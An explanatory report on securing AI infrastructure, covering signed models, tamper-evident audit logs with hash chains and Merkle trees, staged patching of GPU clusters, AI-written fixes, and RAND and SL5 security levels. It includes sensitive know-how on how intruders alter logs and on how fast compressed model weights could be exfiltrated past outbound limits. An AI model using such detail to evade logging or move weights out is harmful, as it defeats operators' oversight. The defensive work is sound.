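Records of where training data came from let a company give less weight to sources that anyone can edit, or leave them out. If a source later turns out to be poisoned, the company can use the records to find which models to retrain.

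### How many publishers sign, and who checks

NVIDIA uses OpenSSF's method to sign every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue. This is one publisher's policy, and it does not show how many customers verify the signatures before loading a model.

The Python Package Index's review of 2025 reported that 17% of that year's uploads included a signed attestation of where they were published from, and more than 20% used Trusted Publishing. Both figures are shares of uploads, so a package updated daily counts for more than a popular one updated twice a year.

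Adoption of bills of materials is harder to judge. US government buyers have asked software suppliers for them, along with signed forms describing how they develop their products, but that doesn't establish whether the lists are complete or whether anyone uses them. Signatures can also go unused by recipients. For example, Python's standard installer did not check attestations when the Python Package Index introduced them in November 2024.

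## Audit logs that reveal tampering

When an intruder gets past signatures and start-up checks, the operator has to find out what the intruder did. After the October attack on LiteLLM, for example, a customer would have wanted to know which of its servers had installed the malicious release and which passwords those servers held. The answers are usually in logs, the records that computers keep of what happens on them.

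In *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) and agencies from eight other countries warn that some attackers alter or delete the logs on a machine they have broken into. A tamper-evident log reveals such tampering to anyone who holds an earlier checkpoint (a short summary of the log at a particular moment), but it cannot prevent it.

### What to record

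| Event | What to record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware change | Device, old and new hashes, who approved it | Malicious or outdated firmware |
| Administrator action | Account, machine, exact command | Use of a stolen password |
| Weight access | Who read the weights, and how much | Theft of the model |
| Job start | Who started it, and on which accelerators | Stolen computing time |
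| Code version | Hash of every package and container | Servers that ran a malicious release |
| Model download | Source, hash, result of the signature check | An altered model |
| Inference request | Customer, time, model version, hashes of the prompt and answer | Answers that someone changed afterwards |
| AI agent's action | Tool, input, result, whose permission it used | An agent that went beyond its task |

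The ACSC and its partners want each log entry to include an accurate time, the device, the user and the command, where these apply. All machines should get the time from the same trustworthy source. Otherwise an investigator may be unable to tell whether an administrator logged in before or after someone copied the weights.

Logging commands matters because many intruders now "live off the land", using the administration tools already on a machine instead of bringing their own malware. CISA (2024) cited the growth of this technique as a reason for issuing the guidance. A scan for malicious files finds nothing then, but a log of commands may show an administrator's account doing something it has never done before.

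The agencies wrote for ordinary organisations, so their priorities need adjusting for AI. They put the machines that run hypervisors in the same lower-priority group as printers. For a company that rents out GPUs, the hypervisor belongs near the top, because whoever controls it can read the work of every customer who isn't using confidential computing.

RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) is more specific to AI. Its baseline checklist calls for regular audits of how people and programs use a model. The extended list adds tamper-evident logs of all inputs and outputs, and a record of every change to training data, model code and settings. It also recommends that people reach the weights only through a dedicated program, to prevent copying. Such a program would also give the operator one place to log every access.

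### Hash chains

Suppose a server logs four events, each as a three-digit number. The toy hash is again the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Event | Entry | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator logs in | 208 | 14 |
| The administrator copies the weights | 415 | 27 |
| The administrator installs new firmware | 640 | 58 |
| A training job starts | 933 | 60 |

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the previous one. The chain follows the same rule as the measured-boot register and starts at 00. Appending the first hash, 14, gives 0014, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 97. Then 1427 leaves 69, 6958 leaves 71, and 7160 leaves 79, which is the checkpoint.

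An intruder who wants to hide the theft could change 415 to 416, which might stand for a routine disk check. The hash of that entry becomes 28, and the chain now runs 14, 70, 74, 88. If the intruder also rewrites the stored hashes to match, a reader who has only the log would find nothing wrong with it. An auditor who had written down the original final hash, 79, would see that the log now ends in 88.

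The auditor's checkpoint covers only the entries that existed when the auditor received it. If the operator sends checkpoints at noon and one o'clock, an intruder who breaks in at 12:05 has 55 minutes to remove the evidence.

### Merkle trees

Checking an old entry in a long chain is slow, because the checker has to repeat every later step. For the first of a million entries, that takes the hashes of the other 999,999, or about 32 megabytes with SHA-256. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of the results, until one number remains:

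```
              53
           /      \
        69          40
       /  \        /  \
     14    27    58    60
     |     |     |     |
    208   415   640   933
```

Here 1427 leaves 69, 5860 leaves 40, and 6940 leaves 53. The number at the top, called the root, is the checkpoint.

To prove that the log contains the entry 415, the log's owner sends the auditor that entry, its position and two hashes, 14 and 40. The auditor hashes 415 to get 27, combines 14 and 27 to get 69, and combines 69 and 40 to get 53. This matches the checkpoint, so the entry is in the log. With 416, the auditor would have got 28, then 70, then 56, which doesn't match the checkpoint.

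Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes.

The auditor can also check that a growing log still contains all its earlier entries. If three more entries arrive and their combined hash is 22, the new root is the hash of 5322, which is 84. An auditor who already holds 53 needs only 22 to confirm that the new log extends the old one. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates, shows that this proof never needs more than about one hash per level of the tree, plus one, or at most 21 hashes for a million entries.

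### Who holds the checkpoint

If the log's owner keeps the only copy of the checkpoint, neither structure protects anyone from the owner. An employee, or an intruder with enough access, can change an entry, recalculate the root and replace the old checkpoint. The owner therefore has to give a copy of the checkpoint to someone it does not control, such as a customer, an auditor or another company.

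One 32-byte root an hour adds up to only about 280 kilobytes a year, not counting signatures. The root reveals nothing useful about the entries, so a cloud company could give it to a competitor.

An outside holder must also watch for an owner who keeps two versions of the log. The owner could show an auditor the true log, with root 53, and show a customer the altered one, with root 56. Each version would pass every test when checked alone. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their auditing method fails against such a log, and conclude that users must treat the log as a trusted third party. The auditor and the customer could catch the owner by comparing roots. In some newer designs, independent witnesses sign each root, and readers reject a root that too few witnesses have signed.

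Checkpoints do not help if the log was wrong from the start. If an intruder switches off logging before copying the weights, the log has no entry for the copying. The operator can number the entries and have each server report every minute, so that a missing number or report raises an alarm, but this does not reveal a server that leaves out one kind of event and reports the rest.

A compromised server can also write false entries, such as the incorrect start-up hash that the UEFI flaw of October 2026 made possible. A tamper-evident log would preserve those entries unchanged. The best defence is a second record from a machine the intruder does not control. If a server's log shows no large file transfers but the network switch recorded a terabyte leaving that server overnight, someone should investigate.

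### Where to keep the log

A remote collector is a separate machine that receives each entry as soon as a server writes it. An intruder who later takes over the server cannot erase the entries already sent. The ACSC and its partners recommend putting the collector on its own part of the network, letting very few people delete logs, and recording who views them. The collector is also a tempting target, because one break-in could expose or destroy the records of a whole data centre.

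Write-once storage blocks changes to log entries and their deletion until a set period has passed. RAND includes it in the baseline controls but puts tamper-evident logs only in the extended list. This order makes sense for a company that mainly fears outside intruders, because write-once storage is easy to buy and preserves the entries, while a Merkle tree can only prove that someone has changed them. The tree is more useful to a customer who distrusts the operator, because the operator runs the storage and some products let a senior administrator lift the lock.

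A server's security chip can also sign log entries, together with a counter that only goes up. Someone who steals the collector's password then cannot forge an old entry, and a missing number reveals a deletion. But the chip signs whatever the operating system gives it, so a compromised server can get a valid signature on a false entry. These chips are slow, so a busy server would have to sign one root for each batch of entries.

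The methods work well together. An operator can send entries to a collector immediately, keep them in write-once storage, and give the roots to an outside party.

### Public logs and Private Cloud Compute

Laurie and colleagues designed their logs for the certificates that identify websites. Before such logs existed, an authority could issue a false certificate for a bank's website without the bank finding out. When certificates are recorded in a public log, the bank can search it for any it did not request. This makes a false certificate difficult to hide, though it does not stop anyone from issuing one.

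Sigstore applies this idea to software. Its public log records who signed a file, the file's hash and when it was signed. Model signatures usually go into the same kind of log. A publisher can set up an alert for every new entry in its name. LiteLLM could have learned of the unplanned October release from such an alert, even though the release had a valid signature.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple said in 2024 that it would publish every production version of their software and list it in a public, append-only log (quoted in Willison, 2024). The phone sends data only to a server whose attestation shows that it is running software listed in the log.

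With an ordinary log, people discover a bad version after it has run, but with Apple's Private Cloud Compute, phones withhold data from any server running a version that Apple hasn't publicly listed. Suppose a dishonest employee installed a version that saved users' questions. Phones would refuse to use that server unless Apple had listed the version, in which case outside researchers could find the code that saved the questions. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that Apple also released a virtual research lab and a detailed security guide to help researchers inspect the system.

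This protection restricts even Apple's own staff. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple rules out any special access that would let engineers bypass the privacy protections, even during a serious outage. The system also depends on Apple's hardware reporting accurately, on phones and researchers receiving the same list, and on someone reading the software closely enough to find a flaw.

Private Cloud Compute is the strongest use of a transparency log in AI so far, but other companies would find it hard to copy because Apple makes the phone, the server and the operating system. A typical AI data centre runs drivers and firmware from many suppliers, who often do not publish their code. Its operator could list the hashes of this software, but outsiders could not check what the unpublished code does.

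### Volume, privacy and logs nobody reads

An AI service that answers a billion requests a day and stores five kilobytes of text for each would accumulate 5 terabytes a day, or about 2.7 petabytes over 18 months. Storing one 32-byte hash per request instead would take 32 gigabytes a day.

Eighteen months is a sensible period to keep logs, because the ACSC and its partners say that an organisation can take that long to discover an incident. They add that default retention periods are often too short, and that many systems overwrite their oldest entries when the disk fills up. RAND's baseline calls for keeping the entry records of computing facilities for 90 days. An operator that kept them only that long, and discovered an altered server after a year, would have lost the record of who had been in the room. Entry records take up little space, so there is little reason to delete them so soon.

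Full logs of prompts are a privacy risk because they would let the server's operator read the hospital's patient records, which encryption otherwise hides. Logs can also help an intruder plan the next move. The hacking group Volt Typhoon, which has targeted critical infrastructure since 2021, searched its victims' logs for successful logins.

The operator can reduce the risk by putting only hashes in the tree and keeping the text elsewhere, encrypted with the customer's key. If the customer later produces a prompt, its hash will show whether it is the original. Anyone could guess a short prompt, such as "Do I have cancer?", hash it and look for a match. Adding a secret random number to each prompt before hashing prevents this. If a patient asks the hospital to delete a question, the hospital can delete the text and the random number while leaving the tree intact.

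Reviewing the logs still takes staff time. If a data centre records a million events a day and its software wrongly flags one in a thousand, analysts get 1,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, these take 83 hours, or the full working day of about ten people. The ACSC and its partners suggest filtering the logs before analysis and comparing them with a baseline of normal behaviour. They also suggest looking for unexpected clearing of logs, which should be a high priority because it has few innocent explanations. Someone also has to compare the checkpoints, because a Merkle tree reveals tampering only if it is checked.

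### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. Systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

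Providers of high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for organisations that use these systems.

In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The hospital's diagnostic model would probably fall in this second group. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public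 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The EU AI Act does not prescribe a log format, and Article 12 does not require a hash chain or an outside checkpoint. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that ordinary logging can easily capture an agent's actions, but a company may struggle to prove six months later that nobody has changed the record. Article 12 also covers the AI system rather than the data centre, so a company could comply without logging any changes to server firmware. The Act's minimum retention period for logs is six months, but the ACSC and its partners say an organisation can take 18 months to discover a break-in.

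## Automated patching of AI clusters

An operator can use logs to find out how an intruder got in, but the intruder can return the same way until someone fixes the flaw. Fixing it in an AI data centre means changing software on thousands of busy machines. An automated pipeline can do this quickly, but it can also spread a bad update at the same speed.

### One update from start to finish

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a GPU driver that lets an ordinary program take over the host. The fix goes through these steps:

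1. The driver's maker reproduces the flaw, ideally with a small program that triggers it every time.
2. Engineers write a fix, then check that the trigger no longer works and that the driver still passes its older tests.
3. The maker builds the new version and signs it.
4. The operator installs it on a few servers, often called canaries.
5. Monitoring software compares the canaries with other servers, looking for crashes, errors and lost speed.
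6. If the canaries behave normally, the pipeline updates larger and larger groups.
7. If they don't, the pipeline stops and restores the old version.

Canaries quickly reveal an update that breaks most machines, but they can miss a rarer fault. If a new driver crashes one server in 1,000 each day, a one-day trial on 25 servers has only a 2.5% chance of showing a crash. A cluster of 1,250 servers would average more than one crash a day, but staff could easily overlook these among ordinary breakdowns.

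### Two firmware images and a version counter

A failed firmware update can leave a server unable to start. For this reason, many devices can store two copies of their firmware, called images. The server keeps running image A while the updater writes the new version to image B, then restarts from B. If B doesn't report within a few minutes that it is working, a timer restarts the server from A.

An intruder can also use an old firmware version, because its signature is still valid. Rollback protection prevents this by running only firmware whose version number is greater than a value in secure memory (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Part II*).

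Suppose the value is 6, image A holds the vulnerable version 7, and image B holds the corrected version 8. Raising the value to 7 permanently blocks version 7. If the operator does this too early and version 8 is faulty, the server has no working firmware it will accept. The pipeline should therefore raise the value last, once version 8 has been shown to work reliably. Until then, an intruder with enough control of the server could return it to version 7.

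Some chips keep this value in fuses and burn at least one for each increase. The fuses can run out, so makers often reserve increases for releases that fix serious flaws.

### Live patching

Linux can apply some fixes without a restart. Live patching loads a corrected function into memory and redirects calls from the old function to the new one. Linux switches each running task to the new code when the task is not in the middle of executing the old code.

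Linux live patching works well for a small fix, such as adding a missing length check. It is much harder if the fix changes how the program arranges its data, because the data already in memory have the old arrangement. Live patching also does not cover the firmware in a BMC or network card, and replacing a GPU driver normally means stopping the jobs on that GPU.

The operator must also install the fix on disk, or the flaw will return at the next restart. The start-up measurements used for attestation still describe the unpatched system, so a customer who wants proof of the fix needs additional evidence.

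### Separate signing keys

In October's attack on LiteLLM, the attackers needed control of only one release pipeline to sign and publish a malicious version. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification, limits the damage from a stolen key by dividing signing among four roles.

| Role | What it signs | What a thief could do with its key alone |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Replace the other keys and take over the system |
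| Targets | The hashes of approved files | Approve a malicious file, but not get servers to accept it |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current file lists | Very little without the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot, with an early expiry date | Hide new releases from servers |

A server checking for updates starts with the timestamp, which identifies the current snapshot. The snapshot identifies the current list of files, and the list gives the hash of each file. An attacker without the root key would need the keys for all three other roles to deliver a malicious file.

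The expiry date protects against an attacker who controls the network and keeps sending a server last month's files, all with valid signatures, to hide the release of a fix. If timestamps expire after a day, the server detects that something is wrong.

The timestamp key has to be online because it signs often. The root key can stay offline, and a project can require signatures from, say, three of five root keys held by different people. TUF does not help if malicious code enters the product before the product is signed.

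### Why AI clusters resist patching

Meta's training clusters are difficult to patch because the servers in a training job have to stay synchronised, so one slow or faulty server holds up all the others (Meta, 2024). Meta updates about 50 different components, and problems are often hard to trace to any one of them.

Versions also have to be compatible. A new release of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs, may require a newer driver on every server in the cluster, and that driver may require newer firmware. Engineers then have to retest the speed and accuracy of their models, because a new library can change either.

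Meta upgrades its AI clusters with a "maintenance train", in which a scheduler takes a small group of servers out of service, installs all their waiting upgrades, returns them to service and moves on to the next group. Firmware and other low-level components may differ between servers for a while, but every server in a job uses the same CUDA library. The train stops automatically if Meta runs short of spare capacity.

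By 2024 the scheduler was handling a million operations a day. In a later @Scale talk, *MAINTAINING LARGE SCALE AI CAPACITY @META*, Meta says that health checks developed with NVIDIA let it install critical upgrades continuously across nearly a hundred clusters. Meta has shown that frequent updates are possible at this scale, though it has an unusually large engineering staff.

### What one update costs

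If the operator of a cluster of 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each (10,000 GPUs in total) updates 2% of the servers at a time, and each batch takes 45 minutes, the full update takes 50 batches of 25 servers, or 37.5 hours.

If the servers run small, independent jobs, only the batch being updated stops working. Each GPU loses 45 minutes, so the total loss is 10,000 × 0.75 = 7,500 GPU-hours.

A training job that needs all 1,250 servers cannot run while any of them is unavailable. If the cluster has no spares, all 10,000 GPUs sit idle for 37.5 hours, and the loss is 375,000 GPU-hours, 50 times as much.

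Suppose instead that the operator has 25 spare servers. It updates the spares, swaps them for 25 servers in the job, updates those, and repeats. The job can run during each update, but it must restart from its last saved copy after each swap. If each restart takes 15 minutes, the job loses 50 × 10,000 × 0.25 = 125,000 GPU-hours over 50 swaps, and the spares are unavailable for other work.

Larger batches mean fewer restarts but more spare servers, a trade-off Meta describes. The operator could also make a swap whenever a breakdown forces a restart anyway. At ten breakdowns a day, 50 swaps would take about five days and add few interruptions.

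For a synchronised job, updating every server at once takes the least compute, about 10,000 GPU-hours including one restart, but a faulty update could then disable the whole cluster. A sensible compromise is to test the update on a few servers outside the job, then install it everywhere during a planned stop.

### How quickly attackers and defenders move

Mandiant, Google's security company, estimates the average time attackers take to exploit a flaw after a patch becomes available. This average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before a patch was available.

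This average covers only the small minority of flaws that attackers used. The security company Rapid7 confirmed that attackers exploited 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. That was still only 0.8% of those disclosed, according to its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026).

Patching is still useful when the average time from patch to exploitation is negative. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint that at least two groups exploited before the patch and three more afterwards. Prompt patching could have protected customers from the later groups.

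Many organisations are slow to patch. Verizon studied more than 13,000 of them and found that in 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. CyberScoop reports that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. These figures cover organisations in general, and there is no comparable public figure for AI clusters.

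US agencies now have much less time to patch the riskiest flaws. In June 2026, CISA issued a directive that ranks flaws by risk, and gave attackers' use of AI as one reason for urgency (CISA, 2026). *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026) lists deadlines of three days, 14 days, 60 days or the next upgrade. CISA had previously allowed 14 to 21 days for most flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

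*US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that new rules give US agencies three calendar days to fix equipment affected by the most dangerous flaws, disable it or disconnect it from the internet. In October, CISA set a Thursday deadline for agencies to address exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The new rules take full effect on 7 December 2026, and FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, is extending them to its providers.

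The law firm Wiley Rein calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), and points out that the three-day limit assumes a fix already exists. The example cluster's 37.5-hour update would meet that limit, but waiting five days for natural breakdowns would not. Firmware fixes can take longer. HPE released its fix for October's UEFI flaw about four weeks after the shared code was fixed.

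### AI-written fixes in DARPA's competition

AI could shorten the time needed to write a fix. The US defence research agency DARPA tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that searched real open-source programs for planted flaws and repaired them without human help.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competing systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for them. In *SoK* (2026), Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, of which the systems patched 12.

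Reliability mattered as much as skill. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for second place, largely because its system kept working for the whole final. Two other teams' systems stalled, probably in part because building one of the programs, the network analyser Wireshark, took about a terabyte of disk space.

A patch that passes its tests can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents the same planted flaws and had experts review every patch that passed the automatic checks. The experts rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's. Two of the best teams in the competition had 16–21% of their patches rejected.

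Some of the rejected patches hid a crash without removing its cause, for example by limiting how often a faulty loop could repeat. Another rejected patch stopped an image program from crashing but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several attacks, run the patched program on random inputs, or have a model criticise the patch.

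The agents used models from 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of today's agents. But the reason for the errors remains, because automatic tests still cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. A pipeline that installs AI-written fixes therefore still needs expert review and a gradual release.

### The backlog on maintainers

Since then, finding flaws has become much easier. By 13 November 2026, the number of flaws publicly disclosed that year had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model.

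Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April to let companies use Mythos to find flaws, and Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects. By 22 May it had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings by November, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed.

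The 217 recorded fixes cannot include every repair, because a single Firefox release in April contained 271 fixes for flaws Mythos had found. Projects also sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the early data "fishy" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Still, between September and November Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded only 15 more fixes, so discovery is outpacing recorded repairs.

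The quality of the reports varies between projects. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck. The maintainer of the code-analysis tool radare2 received 372 reports in one email and spotted no false positives. He had already fixed the flaws that OpenAI's Daybreak programme found earlier in the year.

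Even accurate vulnerability reports can overwhelm a small project. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) explains that radare2 is one person's hobby and has a policy of fixing known flaws within 24 hours. To meet that deadline, the maintainer would have had less than four minutes for each report.

Companies that run these searches have started to check findings and propose fixes themselves. GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Anthropic's free scanner includes proposed fixes in its reports (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). Maintainers still have to check these fixes, given the results of the DARPA competition.

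Delays are also becoming more dangerous. Anthropic explains that researchers conventionally publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Verizon's median of 43 days to a full fix would use up nearly all of the period after a patch.

AI may also help attackers find the flaw before its details are public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that projects have to release fixes faster because AI agents can turn public clues into working attacks. A fix in public source code is one such clue. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that appear in a project's main code but not in the released versions people use. Attackers can read these fixes before users can install them.

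### SolarWinds and CrowdStrike

Faster updates also carry risks. In 2020 hackers working for Russian intelligence got into the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and added malware to its product. The company signed the infected software and sent it out as a routine update, which about 18,000 customers installed. The hackers then spied on a much smaller number of them, including US government agencies.

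Canary deployments would probably not have helped. The malware waited up to two weeks before contacting its controllers, and customers' servers otherwise worked normally. Malicious updates began going out in March, and nobody publicly identified the attack until December. Comparing the product with an independent build from clean source code would have been more likely to expose it.

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 began when the security company unknowingly sent a faulty settings file to its software on Windows computers. The file referred to a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20, so the software read past the end of a list in memory and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had affected about 8.5 million computers. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

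Canaries would almost certainly have caught the faulty CrowdStrike file, because the computers crashed within minutes. Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's program, but settings files went to everyone at once. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. AI operators should therefore stage every change that can stop a server, including changes to settings.

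Even when a fix is urgent, it is worth running it on a few machines for an hour before patching the rest of the cluster. Hendrix and Faler list outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US agencies in one week of November 2026, and cite reporting that suggests hurried patches caused them.

### Chips that stop without updates

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that controls the chip's connection to the outside world. This processor could make updates compulsory, for example by requiring a firmware update every three months and blocking the chip if the update did not arrive.

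Updates would take up little computing time. The example cluster provides about 21.6 million GPU-hours in 90 days. An update that takes 7,500 GPU-hours uses about 0.03% of that total, and even the 375,000 lost by a synchronised job without spares is less than 2%.

The security benefit is also limited. Attackers often exploit a flaw within days, so a three-month deadline would do little against the fastest of them. It would mainly force updates on neglected machines that would otherwise stay vulnerable for years.

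The main objection is that whoever controls the updates gains power over the chip's owner. They could switch chips off by withholding approval, as with the operating licences that Representative Foster wants, and could also add new restrictions in the next update. The proposal is partly meant to allow this, because the same updates could carry rules about which models the chips may train. An attack on the update service or a long outage could also stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

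Petrie and colleagues would let different parties set the rules, from the chip's owner to a group of states. They want the design to be open source so that outsiders can look for back doors. Petrie and Aarne add that an update should require approval from enough of the parties named in advance.

Shared control reduces the danger of one party abusing its power. However, if all five members of a group must approve each update, any one of them can stop every chip by refusing. If three approvals are enough, three members can impose a rule on the other two and on the owner. Letting chips run indefinitely on their last approved firmware would remove the power to switch them off, but it would also let owners ignore updates again.

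## Combining the protections against state attackers

A laboratory that fears a foreign intelligence service needs many protections at once because each addresses different attacks. Compulsory updates can fix a flaw in a driver, while careful hiring reduces the risk that an engineer takes a bribe. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how to prevent theft of the weights, draws on interviews with 32 experts and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

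| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious employees | Restricted programs for reaching the weights, two independent layers of security |
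| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

SL4 and SL5, the top two levels, differ mainly in how much a state wants the weights. The institutions in the SL4 group can each run more than 100 operations a year at that level, but only a handful of operations get the resources that SL5 is meant to withstand.

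RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Eight are probably out of reach for criminals but feasible for states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5, its security level for stopping the most capable states, was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels therefore rest on informed opinion, and RAND presents them as benchmarks rather than a complete standard.

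### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the highest level into a design that laboratories can build. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. They thank contributors including OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), but add that the contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

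The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of public knowledge and work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The design is meant mainly for a laboratory close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a laboratory to get a model's value increasingly from its own research and less from selling access. The design depends on this shift because it disconnects the model from the internet, which prevents the public from using it.

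The standard is a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls that many organisations already follow. The version that Thiergart and colleagues updated in June has 43 controls. They cover measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and a laboratory would also need many ordinary controls. The aim is to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, and to let a laboratory reach it within six months of deciding to.

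### One set of weights inside the design

Suppose a laboratory trains a one-terabyte model with a trillion weights.

All the work takes place on a network with no outside connections. It can span several sites, but every room with access must meet standards based on those for rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Wireless devices are banned, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

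The weights stay in a weight enclave, a smaller isolated network at a single site. The laboratory trains and runs the model there, and researchers who study its inner workings must use the enclave too. Nobody can write and run code there interactively, because engineers must test and sign every program first. Experiments that the model writes run on confined machines outside the enclave.

As in Ascend-CC, each accelerator in the enclave blocks the host processor from accessing its memory. The accelerator runs only signed code and encrypts whatever it sends to other accelerators. The laboratory must also stop a compromised host from combining approved operations to steal data.

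Electronic equipment gives off radio waves that can reveal what it is processing. Shielded racks weaken these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

Staff belong to one of five vetting tiers. Only those in the highest tier may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people, including at least one from the highest tier, must also approve operations on the weights.

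### How long a theft would take

The enclave's last defence is a hardware limit on how much data can leave it each second. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than 10 gigabytes over the network, however clever the attack, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out. The shortest possible time for a theft is:

time = size of the weights in bits / outbound limit in bits per second

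A thief could shrink the example model's terabyte of weights (8 trillion bits) before stealing them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that about one bit per weight is feasible if the thief retrains the model afterwards to repair the damage from compression. That would reduce the model to 125 gigabytes.

| Outbound limit | Full weights | Weights compressed to one bit each |
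|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 32 megabits per second | 2.9 days | 8.7 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 12 days |
| 0.32 megabits per second | 289 days | 36 days |

The laboratory's researchers need to get results out through the same link. If they want a million tokens a second at four bytes each, the link must carry 32 megabits per second, which is enough for a thief to take the compressed weights overnight.

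Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the model's working notes inside the enclave. If these make up nine-tenths of the tokens, the laboratory can lower the limit to 3.2 megabits per second. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* adds that text is generally easier to compress than weights. Compressing the remaining text to a tenth of its size would let the laboratory lower the limit to 0.32 megabits per second, and stealing the weights would then take at least 36 days. A thief who used the whole link would block the researchers' results and probably attract attention, while using only a tenth of it would stretch the theft to about a year.

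RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some called them an extremely useful defence with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful. Their value depends largely on how the laboratory uses the model. A public service that sends a billion one-kilobyte answers a day sends out a terabyte, which is the size of the weights, so a limit that allows this traffic would also let a thief take a full copy in a day.

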